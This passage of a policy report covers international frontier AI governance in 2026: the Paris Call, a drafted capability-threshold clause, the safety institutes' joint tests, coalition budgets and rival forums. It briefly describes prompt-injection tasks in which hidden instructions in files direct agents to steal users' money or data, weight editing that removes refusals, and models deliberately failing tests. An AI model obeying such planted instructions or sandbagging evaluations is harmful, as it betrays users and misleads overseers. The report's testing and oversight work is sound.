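| Governments and companies | Share timely information about serious incidents | Weak: they recognise the value | Members compare the reports they receive |

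The promise about shutdowns is the most useful of these. It covers training and internal use, where the EU's AI Act is weak and where some of the recent accidents happened. It applies only to operations the developer controls, so it doesn't cover a stolen model or copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. It would be stronger with a yearly drill in which an independent evaluator picks the time and measures how long the shutdown takes. Without a drill, outsiders might not learn that a shutdown mechanism doesn't work until a company needs it.

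Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that a national authority has set or recognised. This promise could have real force in France, because EU law already sets duties for developers, but it requires nothing yet in a country without standards for frontier models. Governments could fix this by each promising to adopt or recognise a standard by a certain date.

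Developers also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they do not say what they will do about it. The problem is difficult because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can alter it, and the signatories want to preserve the benefits of open-weight research.

The part on incident reporting is disappointing, because a small coalition could set up a reporting system without American or Chinese help. The signatories call rapid alerts "essential", but agree only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. They do specify that reports should include precursor signals, meaning signs that serious harm may follow, which could cover near misses inside laboratories.

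Governments want the clause on legal responsibility to protect people harmed by AI, including people in other countries, and to give companies legal certainty. These aims may conflict. A cap on damages, for instance, would give companies certainty but limit the compensation victims could receive. The signatories leave national lawmakers to decide how to balance the two aims.

#### How people received it

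The French presidency said the Paris Call was the first text to bring together company commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier summits, where ten companies joined a statement on testing at Bletchley and 16 made safety commitments in Seoul. The Paris Call's promises on internal shutdowns and whistleblowers are more likely to be new.

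The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A developer could therefore disclose an alarming test result and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. BetaKit considers it unclear how the commitments will be enforced or how much they can achieve without the United States and China.

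Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content and that "this is what we need". But he objected that no regulators would follow it up, and argued that voluntary standards had already failed. He is right that a declaration cannot replace regulation. Officials can still use one to agree on what the law should require, and the clauses on whistleblowers and legal responsibility could become legislation.

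### States alone, or companies too

Only AI companies can promise to change how they train and test their models before any law requires it. If they sign the agreement, the coalition also has named executives whom it can question when something goes wrong. But the companies may weaken their duties under the agreement before they sign it.

The two texts of 2026 suggest that this happened with independent evaluation. In the September call, leaders want "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". In the Paris Call, developers will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate", in line with existing practices. At least five of the six states that signed the Paris Call had signed the stricter wording seven weeks earlier, so they had no objection to it in principle. The companies are the obvious explanation for the weaker wording,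 although France may have chosen it to attract Britain, Japan or the United States.

The softer promise could still be more useful than the firm request, because companies actually made it. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some duty to work with independent evaluators, while Google and Meta have not. If OpenAI refused a qualified evaluator, the evaluator could publish the refusal and ask why testing was not appropriate.

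Governments could get the advantages of both approaches by writing two linked texts. They would first agree, without companies present, on what they intend to require. Companies could then sign a separate list of things they will do immediately. If a company rejected a duty, its name would be missing from that item, but the governments' text would not change.

### Whether firmer texts get fewer signatures

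Diplomats often assume that a more demanding text will have fewer signatories, as happened at the summits on military AI. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a more concrete list of 20 principles, Reuters reported. The principles covered human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and the sharing of information about national oversight. Like the blueprint, the new text was not legally binding, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

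Some of the countries that did not sign might not have signed a vague text either. Between the two summits, the American government changed and relations between the United States and its European allies worsened, and a different group of countries attended the second summit. Vagueness does not guarantee support, since the United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris AI summit's statement even though it asked for very little.

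The September call and the Paris Call make the comparison harder still. Twenty countries signed the September call and only six signed the Paris Call, even though the September call is more strongly worded and the Paris Call is full of qualifications. But the September signatories mostly asked others to act, whereas the Paris signatories accepted duties of their own. Governments may worry less about how strongly a text is worded than about whether they will have to do something. The French had also invited only a few leaders, so even if every government at the meeting had signed, the list would have been shorter than Finland and Norway's.

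Founders could accommodate different levels of ambition by writing a short common text and adding optional commitments, each with its own list of signatories. A government might accept incident reporting in November and mandatory testing a year later. The number of countries that accepted each commitment would then matter more than the total number of signatories, and readers could see who had agreed to what.

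### Late signatures and broken promises

Both 2026 texts are open to new endorsements. This is sensible for a declaration, because new endorsements require nothing of the existing signatories and answer some of the complaints about exclusion. Open endorsement becomes riskier once signing gives access to sensitive test results. The text should then state who checks a newcomer's qualifications, how long the check takes and whether one member can block admission. It should also require newcomers to accept the text as it stands, because otherwise each new signature could reopen the negotiations.

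Neither text includes any consequence for a broken promise. Libnanews notes that the French announcement of the Paris Call mentioned no sanctions. A small coalition is unlikely to fine its own members, but it could use milder measures. If a government missed a deadline, for example, the chair could ask for an explanation within 30 days and publish the answer or report that none had come. After another 60 days, the other members could suspend that government's access to shared test results until it caught up. Warnings about active attacks should continue, because cutting them off would harm the patients and bank customers the coalition wants to protect.

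If a company broke its word, governments could also remove it from the list of signatories or stop buying its products. National law may help too. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false public promise about safety could count as deception. A broken promise to run a shutdown drill every year is much easier to prove than a broken promise to support evaluation "where appropriate".

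### Turning one request into a usable clause

The leaders who signed the September call want an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". To make this work, officials need a measure, a trigger, someone to give notice, a deadline and a first action.

The hardest choice is which measure should determine when the agreement's rules apply. In a 2025 review of proposals for international AI agreements, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten recommend a treaty based on computing power. Developers that used more than a set amount in training would face audits, and a network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

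| Measure | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training uses more than 10^26 operations | The developer can estimate it before training | It is a poor guide to what the model can do |
| Capability | The model passes a set test of hacking ability | It is close to the danger itself | The result may come late, and a model may hide its ability |
| Estimated risk | The yearly chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths is above one in 10,000 | It deals directly with the harm people fear | Experts may disagree enormously about the number |
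| Incident | A model breaks into a real system | Victims can report it without the developer's help | Some harm has already happened |

The computing power used to train a model is easy to estimate. Engineers often multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it trains on), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. But developers keep finding more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take only about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later.

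It therefore makes sense to use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test result to decide when to call a meeting. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, from a Brussels think tank, proposed that governments start with interim thresholds in words and improve them over time. Leaders could agree on a sentence such as "a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help", and their safety institutes could turn it into a test in an annex. A clause might then read as follows:

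1. The members' safety institutes will maintain a test in which a model tries, without human help, to take control of a simulated company network. A full test consists of 20 separate attempts.
2. Members will require developers to run the test before selling any model in their markets that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A member's institute may repeat the test.
3. A model crosses the threshold if it succeeds in five or more of the 20 attempts.
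4. Whoever ran the test will notify the coalition's chair within 48 hours of the result.
5. The chair will convene all members by secure video within seven days of the notice. No member can block the meeting.
6. The institute or developer will present the results at the meeting. Within 24 hours, each member will warn its hospitals, banks and power companies, and tell the other members whether it will ask the developer to delay or restrict the model.

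Under this clause, members would have warned their essential services and stated their positions within about ten days of the test, without needing to agree on a common response first. Even a short delay over wording could last past a release.

Before adopting the trigger, officials can calculate how often it would lead to a meeting. Suppose the attempts are independent. A model with a true success rate of 10% would reach five successes in about 4% of full tests, so false alarms would be rare. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach five in about 95% of them. A cruder rule, such as one success in five attempts, would lead to a meeting for the 10% model about 41% of the time.

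The numbers in the clause are illustrations, and specialists would need to choose the real ones. A fairly low trigger is reasonable here because a false alarm would lead only to a meeting and some unnecessary warnings. If the first action were a ban on the model, members would want more attempts, a second laboratory and probably a hearing for the developer.

The clause would be hardest to apply to American and Chinese developers. A declaration cannot force them to run the test, so members would need to write item 2 into their own laws or make it a condition of public contracts. The US government could also stop a company from sharing early results, as it briefly did with Britain's institute. Members could still test the model on the day of its public release. Their warning would come later, but hospitals and banks would have some time to prepare before criminals learned to use the model well.

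A model might also do badly on the test on purpose, or a developer might train it to fail. The coalition should therefore let any member call the same meeting after a serious incident, whatever the test results. The institutes would need to keep some details of the test secret to prevent cheating and to avoid giving attackers something to practise on. They should review the test and the computing threshold every six months.

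Before signing, the members should rehearse the clause on a Friday evening, using an invented test result. The rehearsal would show whether the developer knows whom to call, whether the chair has a secure line to every member government, and whether each government has someone on duty who can decide what to tell its hospitals.

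## Keeping the work going after the launch

The day after Finland and Norway published their call, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said international cooperation on AI safety needed practical work behind it, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Such work often stops when a new host or government arrives. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence, and the international network of AI safety institutes both came out of the early AI summits and continued after the agenda changed. Each had paid staff and something definite to produce, and did not depend on the next summit host for either.

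### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley gave the International AI Safety Report its mandate. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the British government commissioned it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content.

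That discretion probably helped the report survive. Brookings notes that the report was modeled on the UN's climate panel. Governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, but no government can strike a risk from Bengio's report in this way. The experts also make no specific policy recommendations, which leaves governments less to object to. But nominating a panel member is a weak form of support, since a government can do so without accepting any of the findings.

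An interim edition came out in May 2024. It involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The first full report followed in January 2025. The team published shorter updates that October and November because the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", its members wrote in an article quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The second full report, 220 pages long, came out in February 2026.

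The November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists a secretariat of 13 people, eight at the British institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. None of them worked for France or India, so the report could continue even after the Paris organisers gave it a back room. But it depends heavily on Britain, which commissions it, employs most of the secretariat and owns the publication. The work survived Britain's change of government in 2024, but a British government that lost interest could still do more damage to it than any summit host has done.

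### The network of AI safety institutes

In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to create a network of safety institutes. The network began work that November with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the first meeting, delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

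The network's main joint work has been three testing exercises. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* describes the topics of the first, and a presentation by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists the models in the second.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models: two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
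| Subject | General knowledge, use of several languages, invented facts | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Leaks of private information and fraud in nine languages; hacking |
| Lead institutes | American, British and Singaporean | Singaporean for the language tests | Singaporean for leaks and fraud, British for hacking |
| Main lesson about method | Small differences in method change the results | Translation is imperfect and grading partly subjective | Automatic graders often disagree with people |

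The institutes were more interested in whether they could test in the same way than in whether these particular models were safe. A coalition that plans to recognise its members' test results must also work out how to test in the same way.

#### Why the same test gives different results

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 test. The models acted as agents, meaning they planned and carried out tasks with simulated tools such as email or a bank account. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's money or data. The institutes prepared 156 tasks per language, and Singapore ran them on its own testing platform. Two other models and human speakers of each language then graded every run.

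The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The best results were far below those for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise, although the two exercises used different models and tasks.

Automatic grading was one source of error. One grading model disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%. They were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter for Mandarin. If Japan used human graders and Kenya used a model, their results could differ even if the agent behaved identically in both countries.

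Translators also sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool, so the tool stopped working. For some tasks, graders counted an agent as failing if it could not operate the tool. A low pass rate in one language could therefore mean that the agent was dangerous, that it was incompetent or that the translation was wrong.

The sample was also small, and each model did the test only once in each language. If an agent would pass 40% of such tasks in the long run, a sample of 156 would usually give a result between 32% and 48%, so a gap of a few points between two languages could easily be due to chance.

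For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams agreed on the same starting settings and then changed them one at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, which makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Two institutes using different settings could therefore disagree about which model was better at hacking. The testers also found software faults in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so they may have underestimated what the models could do.

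#### Who did the testing

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined every institute's documented role in the three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any exercise. They found no such record for Canada either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of roles.

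An institute that only translates and grades may be unable to repeat a test on its own. The automatic graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan experts who could notice the errors in Kiswahili had little control over the grading system. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

### Whether the work changed with the names

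Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A few months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025, the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*).

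The British institute's work changed least. It led the hacking tests five months after its renaming, and it still runs the report's secretariat and tests new models before release. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that its Alignment Project, which funds research with several partners, had reached £27 million. Alignment research deals with loss of control, so the institute still works on more than crime and cyberattacks, despite the word "security" in its new name.

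The American work changed more. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise. In May 2026, its standards agency, NIST, renamed the consortium of about 280 organisations that supported the American institute. NIST announced that the consortium will now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and on promoting American AI technology. But the consortium is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, and the institute still evaluates frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

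The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the network's reasons for changing its name. The new name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, though members did not give that as a reason. The name is fairly accurate, since members had worked mainly on measurement methods since the first exercise.

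Two months after the renaming, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which members agreed. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and describe it well enough for others to repeat it. UK AISI promised more detailed guidance later in 2026. By July the network had finished its first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network still listed all ten members, including the United States.

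Joint testing has done less well. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after the one in July 2025. The network's name change did not start this gap, which was already nearly five months old by then. A coalition should judge such bodies by what they publish. By that measure the network is still active, but it now produces advice on testing rather than joint tests.

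### Choosing the first projects

Members that do not fully trust one another need projects they can share safely. Bucknall and colleagues considered which technical safety work even rivals such as the United States and China could do together. They assessed the risk that joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

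They found common protocols relatively safe because officials mostly write down what everyone already knows. One example is a shared definition of an AI incident. Another is rules for protecting a model's files from theft, provided no country has to reveal its own defences.

Research on verification also looked promising. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Inspectors can confirm the claim without learning much else. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries observe each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner could plant a backdoor in the checking tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

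Bucknall and colleagues judged shared infrastructure and joint evaluations to be harder. Powerful computers can train dangerous systems as well as test safe ones, and tests for biological weapons can involve knowledge that governments keep secret. They do not advise against such projects, though, and a safety coalition could hardly avoid testing.

A coalition could start with an incident form and a test of open-weight models using public tasks, then share sensitive tests only among members that can protect them. Before running a test, members should agree on which decision it will inform and what result would change that decision, as France's institute recommends in a contribution to the network's 2026 work. If no result would change what any member does, the coalition can spend the money on something else.

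### Six arrangements to settle before the launch

1. Fix the mandate for three years and name the main outputs in the founding text. Changing them should take a two-thirds vote, so that a new chair cannot quietly replace the work.
2. Set up a small secretariat in two countries, and let either office run the essential work alone for six months. This would make the coalition less dependent on one government than the International AI Safety Report is.
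3. Appoint two chairs from different regions, with terms that end in different years. The network had no settled chair between the Paris summit and July 2025, according to Korea AISI. The institutes still completed an exercise in that period, so each project should also have its own leader.
4. Give every output a date and a named official who is responsible for it. The secretariat should publish the list and mark what is late.
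5. Agree on a funding formula, and collect the first payment before the launch.
6. Hold a review meeting at the end of each year. An outside evaluator should report first, and members should then decide whether to continue, change or close each project.

Stable funding affects the quality of testing as well as its survival. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, all of which depended on time-limited resources. One, IrokoBench, had to combine free computing credits from five short-term sources. The most independent projects controlled their own resources and were not necessarily expensive. SAfriSenti, for example, used university hardware and some rented computing power without outside funding, although its reliance on volunteers limited its size.

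Members could contribute part of their share in kind. In 2024, Canada and Britain agreed to arrange secondments between the two countries, and Britain offered to share its institute's priority access to a national computing resource for joint research. But cash should cover the core salaries, because a government can recall seconded officials whenever it needs them at home.

### An illustrative first year

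The plan below is for an imaginary coalition of ten states that starts in January 2027. It has eight testers and a secretariat of six people, about half as many as worked on the November 2025 update of the International AI Safety Report.

| By | Output | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Signed mandate, two chairs, first half of the contributions | Governments |
| 28 February | Three secretariat staff and four testers in post | Chairs |
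| 31 March | Definition of a serious incident and a one-page reporting form | Secretariat |
| 30 April | First incident drill; published plan for the joint test | Secretariat and test team |
| 10 June | First results for two open-weight models, with each member running part of the test | Test team and members' institutes |
| 31 July | All 14 staff in post; second half of the contributions | Chairs and governments |
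| 30 September | Second test, on a commercial model, with methods that others can repeat | Test team |
| 31 October | Report on the first year | Outside evaluator |
| 30 November | Review meeting and plan for 2028 | Governments |

The testing dates are tight but realistic. The network completed its three exercises in about eight months, and the coalition could use the free testing software that the British and Singaporean institutes have built. The June results would be ready before the Geneva summit.

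| Item | How the estimate works | Cost for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 6 people at €120,000 | €720,000 |
| Test team | 8 people at €180,000 | €1,440,000 |
| Computing and paid model access | Two tests, plus repeats | €600,000 |
| Translation and human grading | Two tests in nine languages | €200,000 |
| Meetings and travel | Includes fares for poorer members | €150,000 |
| Legal advice, secure communications and audit | Fixed allowance | €190,000 |
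| Reserve | Late payments and emergencies | €300,000 |
| Total | | €3,600,000 |

These prices are assumptions, but the total is only about 3% of the £100 million with which Britain started the forerunner of its institute. The grading estimate is based on the July 2025 exercise, where 156 tasks, nine languages and two models gave about 2,800 runs. If two people each spent 15 minutes grading every run, the work would take about 1,400 hours in total and cost €70,000 per test at €50 an hour.

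Members could split a fifth of the budget equally and the rest in proportion to GDP. Each of the ten would pay €72,000 plus its share of the remaining €2.88 million. A country with 1% of the members' combined GDP would pay about €101,000, and one with 10% would pay €360,000.

A country with 30% would owe €936,000, but members should cap any contribution at a quarter of the budget, or €900,000, and divide the excess among the others. If that country then left without paying, the coalition would still have €2.7 million. That is enough to pay all 14 salaries and leave €540,000 for everything else, so the group could run fewer tests and still keep its testers.

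### Early signs of failure

Most of these problems become visible months before the work stops, and the chairs can agree in advance on how to respond.

| How the work fails | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The host loses interest | Safety sessions leave the ministers' programme or move to a side room | The other chair asks for the time back, or hosts the session elsewhere |
| Governments stop committing themselves | "Will share" becomes "will explore" in a new draft | The secretariat sends members both versions and asks for a date |
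| Nobody finishes the work | An output is 30 days late and has no new date | The chairs give it to another member or cancel it publicly |
| The money runs out | A payment is 60 days late, or a post stays empty for three months | The chairs use the reserve and publish the unpaid amounts |
| Testers lose access to models | A developer shortens the testing period or delays renewing an agreement | The team tests public models and reports the change |

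The wording of a joint statement matters because a promise only to explore something is hard to break. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* (2024), the British institute "will share" its access to computing power. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers "committed to explore" five areas, and safety is part of one of them. The weaker wording does not prove that Canada lost interest in safety, because the later statement was about technology in general.

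Missed outputs are hard to notice if nobody published a list of the planned ones. The American consortium launched in 2024 with about 200 partners. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. The consortium may have done useful work in private, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it had.

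Testers can lose access to models suddenly, as Britain found in September 2026 when the US government asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Testers may also avoid findings that would annoy the developer in order to protect their access. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on this pressure, which can affect results even when nobody censors them. The coalition should therefore let testers publish without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. Once a year, an outside evaluator could compare the published findings with the original test records to check whether any awkward findings were left out.

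## Working alongside the UN, the G7 and the groups led by Washington and Beijing

A coalition's members will also take part in other forums that deal with AI. The UN has started a dialogue open to every country, the G7 has a reporting scheme for AI companies, and China is founding an organisation in Shanghai. The United States leads a group concerned mainly with the supply of chips and minerals and has begun separate talks with China. The table shows where each forum stood in late November 2026.

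| Forum | What it does | Who belongs | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Debates between governments, companies and others | All 193 UN member states | Part of one theme out of four |
| UN scientific panel | Reviews evidence without recommending policies | 40 experts | Yes, among many other subjects |
| G7 and its Hiroshima process | Leaders' declarations, and voluntary reports by AI companies | Seven countries and the EU, with a wider Friends Group | Yes in the company reports, much less among leaders |
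| World AI Cooperation Organization | Plans to help countries build and use AI | 29 signatories, none of them Western | Unclear so far |
| US-China dialogue | Talks on AI, and a planned channel for incident warnings | Two governments | Yes |
| Pax Silica | Secures supply chains and promotes AI adoption | 24 members | Mainly threats to computer networks and infrastructure |

### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

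The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to keep a promise made in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and public services) first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that wants this forum to agree on safety rules would therefore have to persuade the participants who gave safety a lower priority. The American delegate, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth.

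The scientific panel is more useful to a safety coalition. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found in its first report that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. A coalition could cite the findings and decide for itself how to respond.

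The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments will need to decide at about that time whether to continue the dialogue. One anonymous participant in a July discussion run by Brookings thought the UN could best help by coordinating existing groups rather than writing new rules.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima process

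Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD now publishes companies' reports on how they follow it. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian and adopted nine declarations without mentioning the process. They gave most attention to children's safety online, but also discussed supply chains, incident sharing, AI infrastructure and giving "trusted partners" access to American models.

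Countries outside the G7 can take part in the Hiroshima AI Process through its Friends Group. Norway sent a state secretary, Marte Ingul, to the group's meeting in Japan in March 2026, six months before launching the September call. In *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Ingul (2026) said the process could develop common tools and let members share "what failed and what works". A coalition could start with the forms that companies already fill in for the OECD and add questions on testing and near misses. It should expect less from the G7's leaders, since the United States takes over the presidency in 2027.

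### China's AI cooperation organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China presents itself as a partner that helps countries build their own AI, in contrast to exclusive clubs. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the signatories were mostly large emerging economies, with few from Africa, and that the launch was more about appearances than commitments. One suggestion was that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

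A coalition still has reason to take the organisation seriously, because it makes an offer to the same developing countries that a safety group would like to recruit. China is also less hostile to AI safety than its absence from the September call might suggest. According to the Brookings participants, Chinese AI law includes misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the same categories found in the international safety reports. At a UN summit in July, a Chinese research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. The coalition's testers could share findings on open-weight models with Chinese researchers without their governments joining any organisation.

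### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

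In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had announced a date for that month's meeting or said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after a warning.

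Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without a shared definition one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. He says each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold for notification, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

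Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control, and Trump said the United States opposed global regulation. The Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also told Fox News both leaders want regulations, which is hard to reconcile with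 his stated opposition to global regulation.

The talks matter because only these two governments could agree to slow most frontier development. So far, though, the talks have produced an unwritten understanding and a plan for a channel. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. A working channel might not help other countries, since Washington could warn Beijing about a dangerous agent without telling Ottawa or Nairobi. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a Chinese spokesperson replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

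### Pax Silica, the rival model

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI systems and rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Its founding declaration is not binding. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind it, argues for a small group in much the same way as supporters of a safety coalition. He thinks the G7 and G20 are poorly suited to promoting AI innovation and wanted a more agile structure, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). He also told the *Financial Times* that Pax Silica would help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, a report by the Polish news site XYZ.

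Ten new members, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined the group around its Washington summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the summit, 35 countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It supports "pro-growth" regulation, cross-border investment, new data centres and joint exports of AI technology. The signatories want "secure and trusted" AI, but the statement does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

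At the summit, Helberg said the idea behind the statement was that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported. He said Washington viewed the dangers of AI "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", and defended its careful approach to releasing the most advanced models.

Unlike the September call, Pax Silica also offers its members practical benefits. Its Pax Pass project would speed up customs checks for members' AI goods, starting with a pilot in Panama. The State Department planned three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Still, some participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what the group had to offer without a public roadmap, and thought its funding small for its ambitions. They said many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American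 models after the government's hold on Fable 5. That access may be the main benefit of membership for those countries, though nobody has promised it.

On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect, and resolved to set up working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed groups. Four cover pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and supply-chain security hubs. The fifth, on "SI security and resilience", is the most obvious place for safety work. Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

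### Countries in both groups

Eight of the 20 countries on the launch list published by Finland's president were members of Pax Silica by June. The EU is also a member, and its Commission signed the call.

| Position in Pax Silica | Signatories of the September call |
|---|---|
| Members that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Members that Helberg expected to sign it later | Germany, Netherlands, European Commission |
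| Other members | Finland, Kazakhstan, Norway |
| Not members themselves, but part of the EU | Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Spain |
| Not members and outside the EU | Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |

The National names 21 members and Brookings names three more, which adds up to the reported total of 24. The evidence for Norway's membership comes from The National's list, but without Norway the count would fall short.

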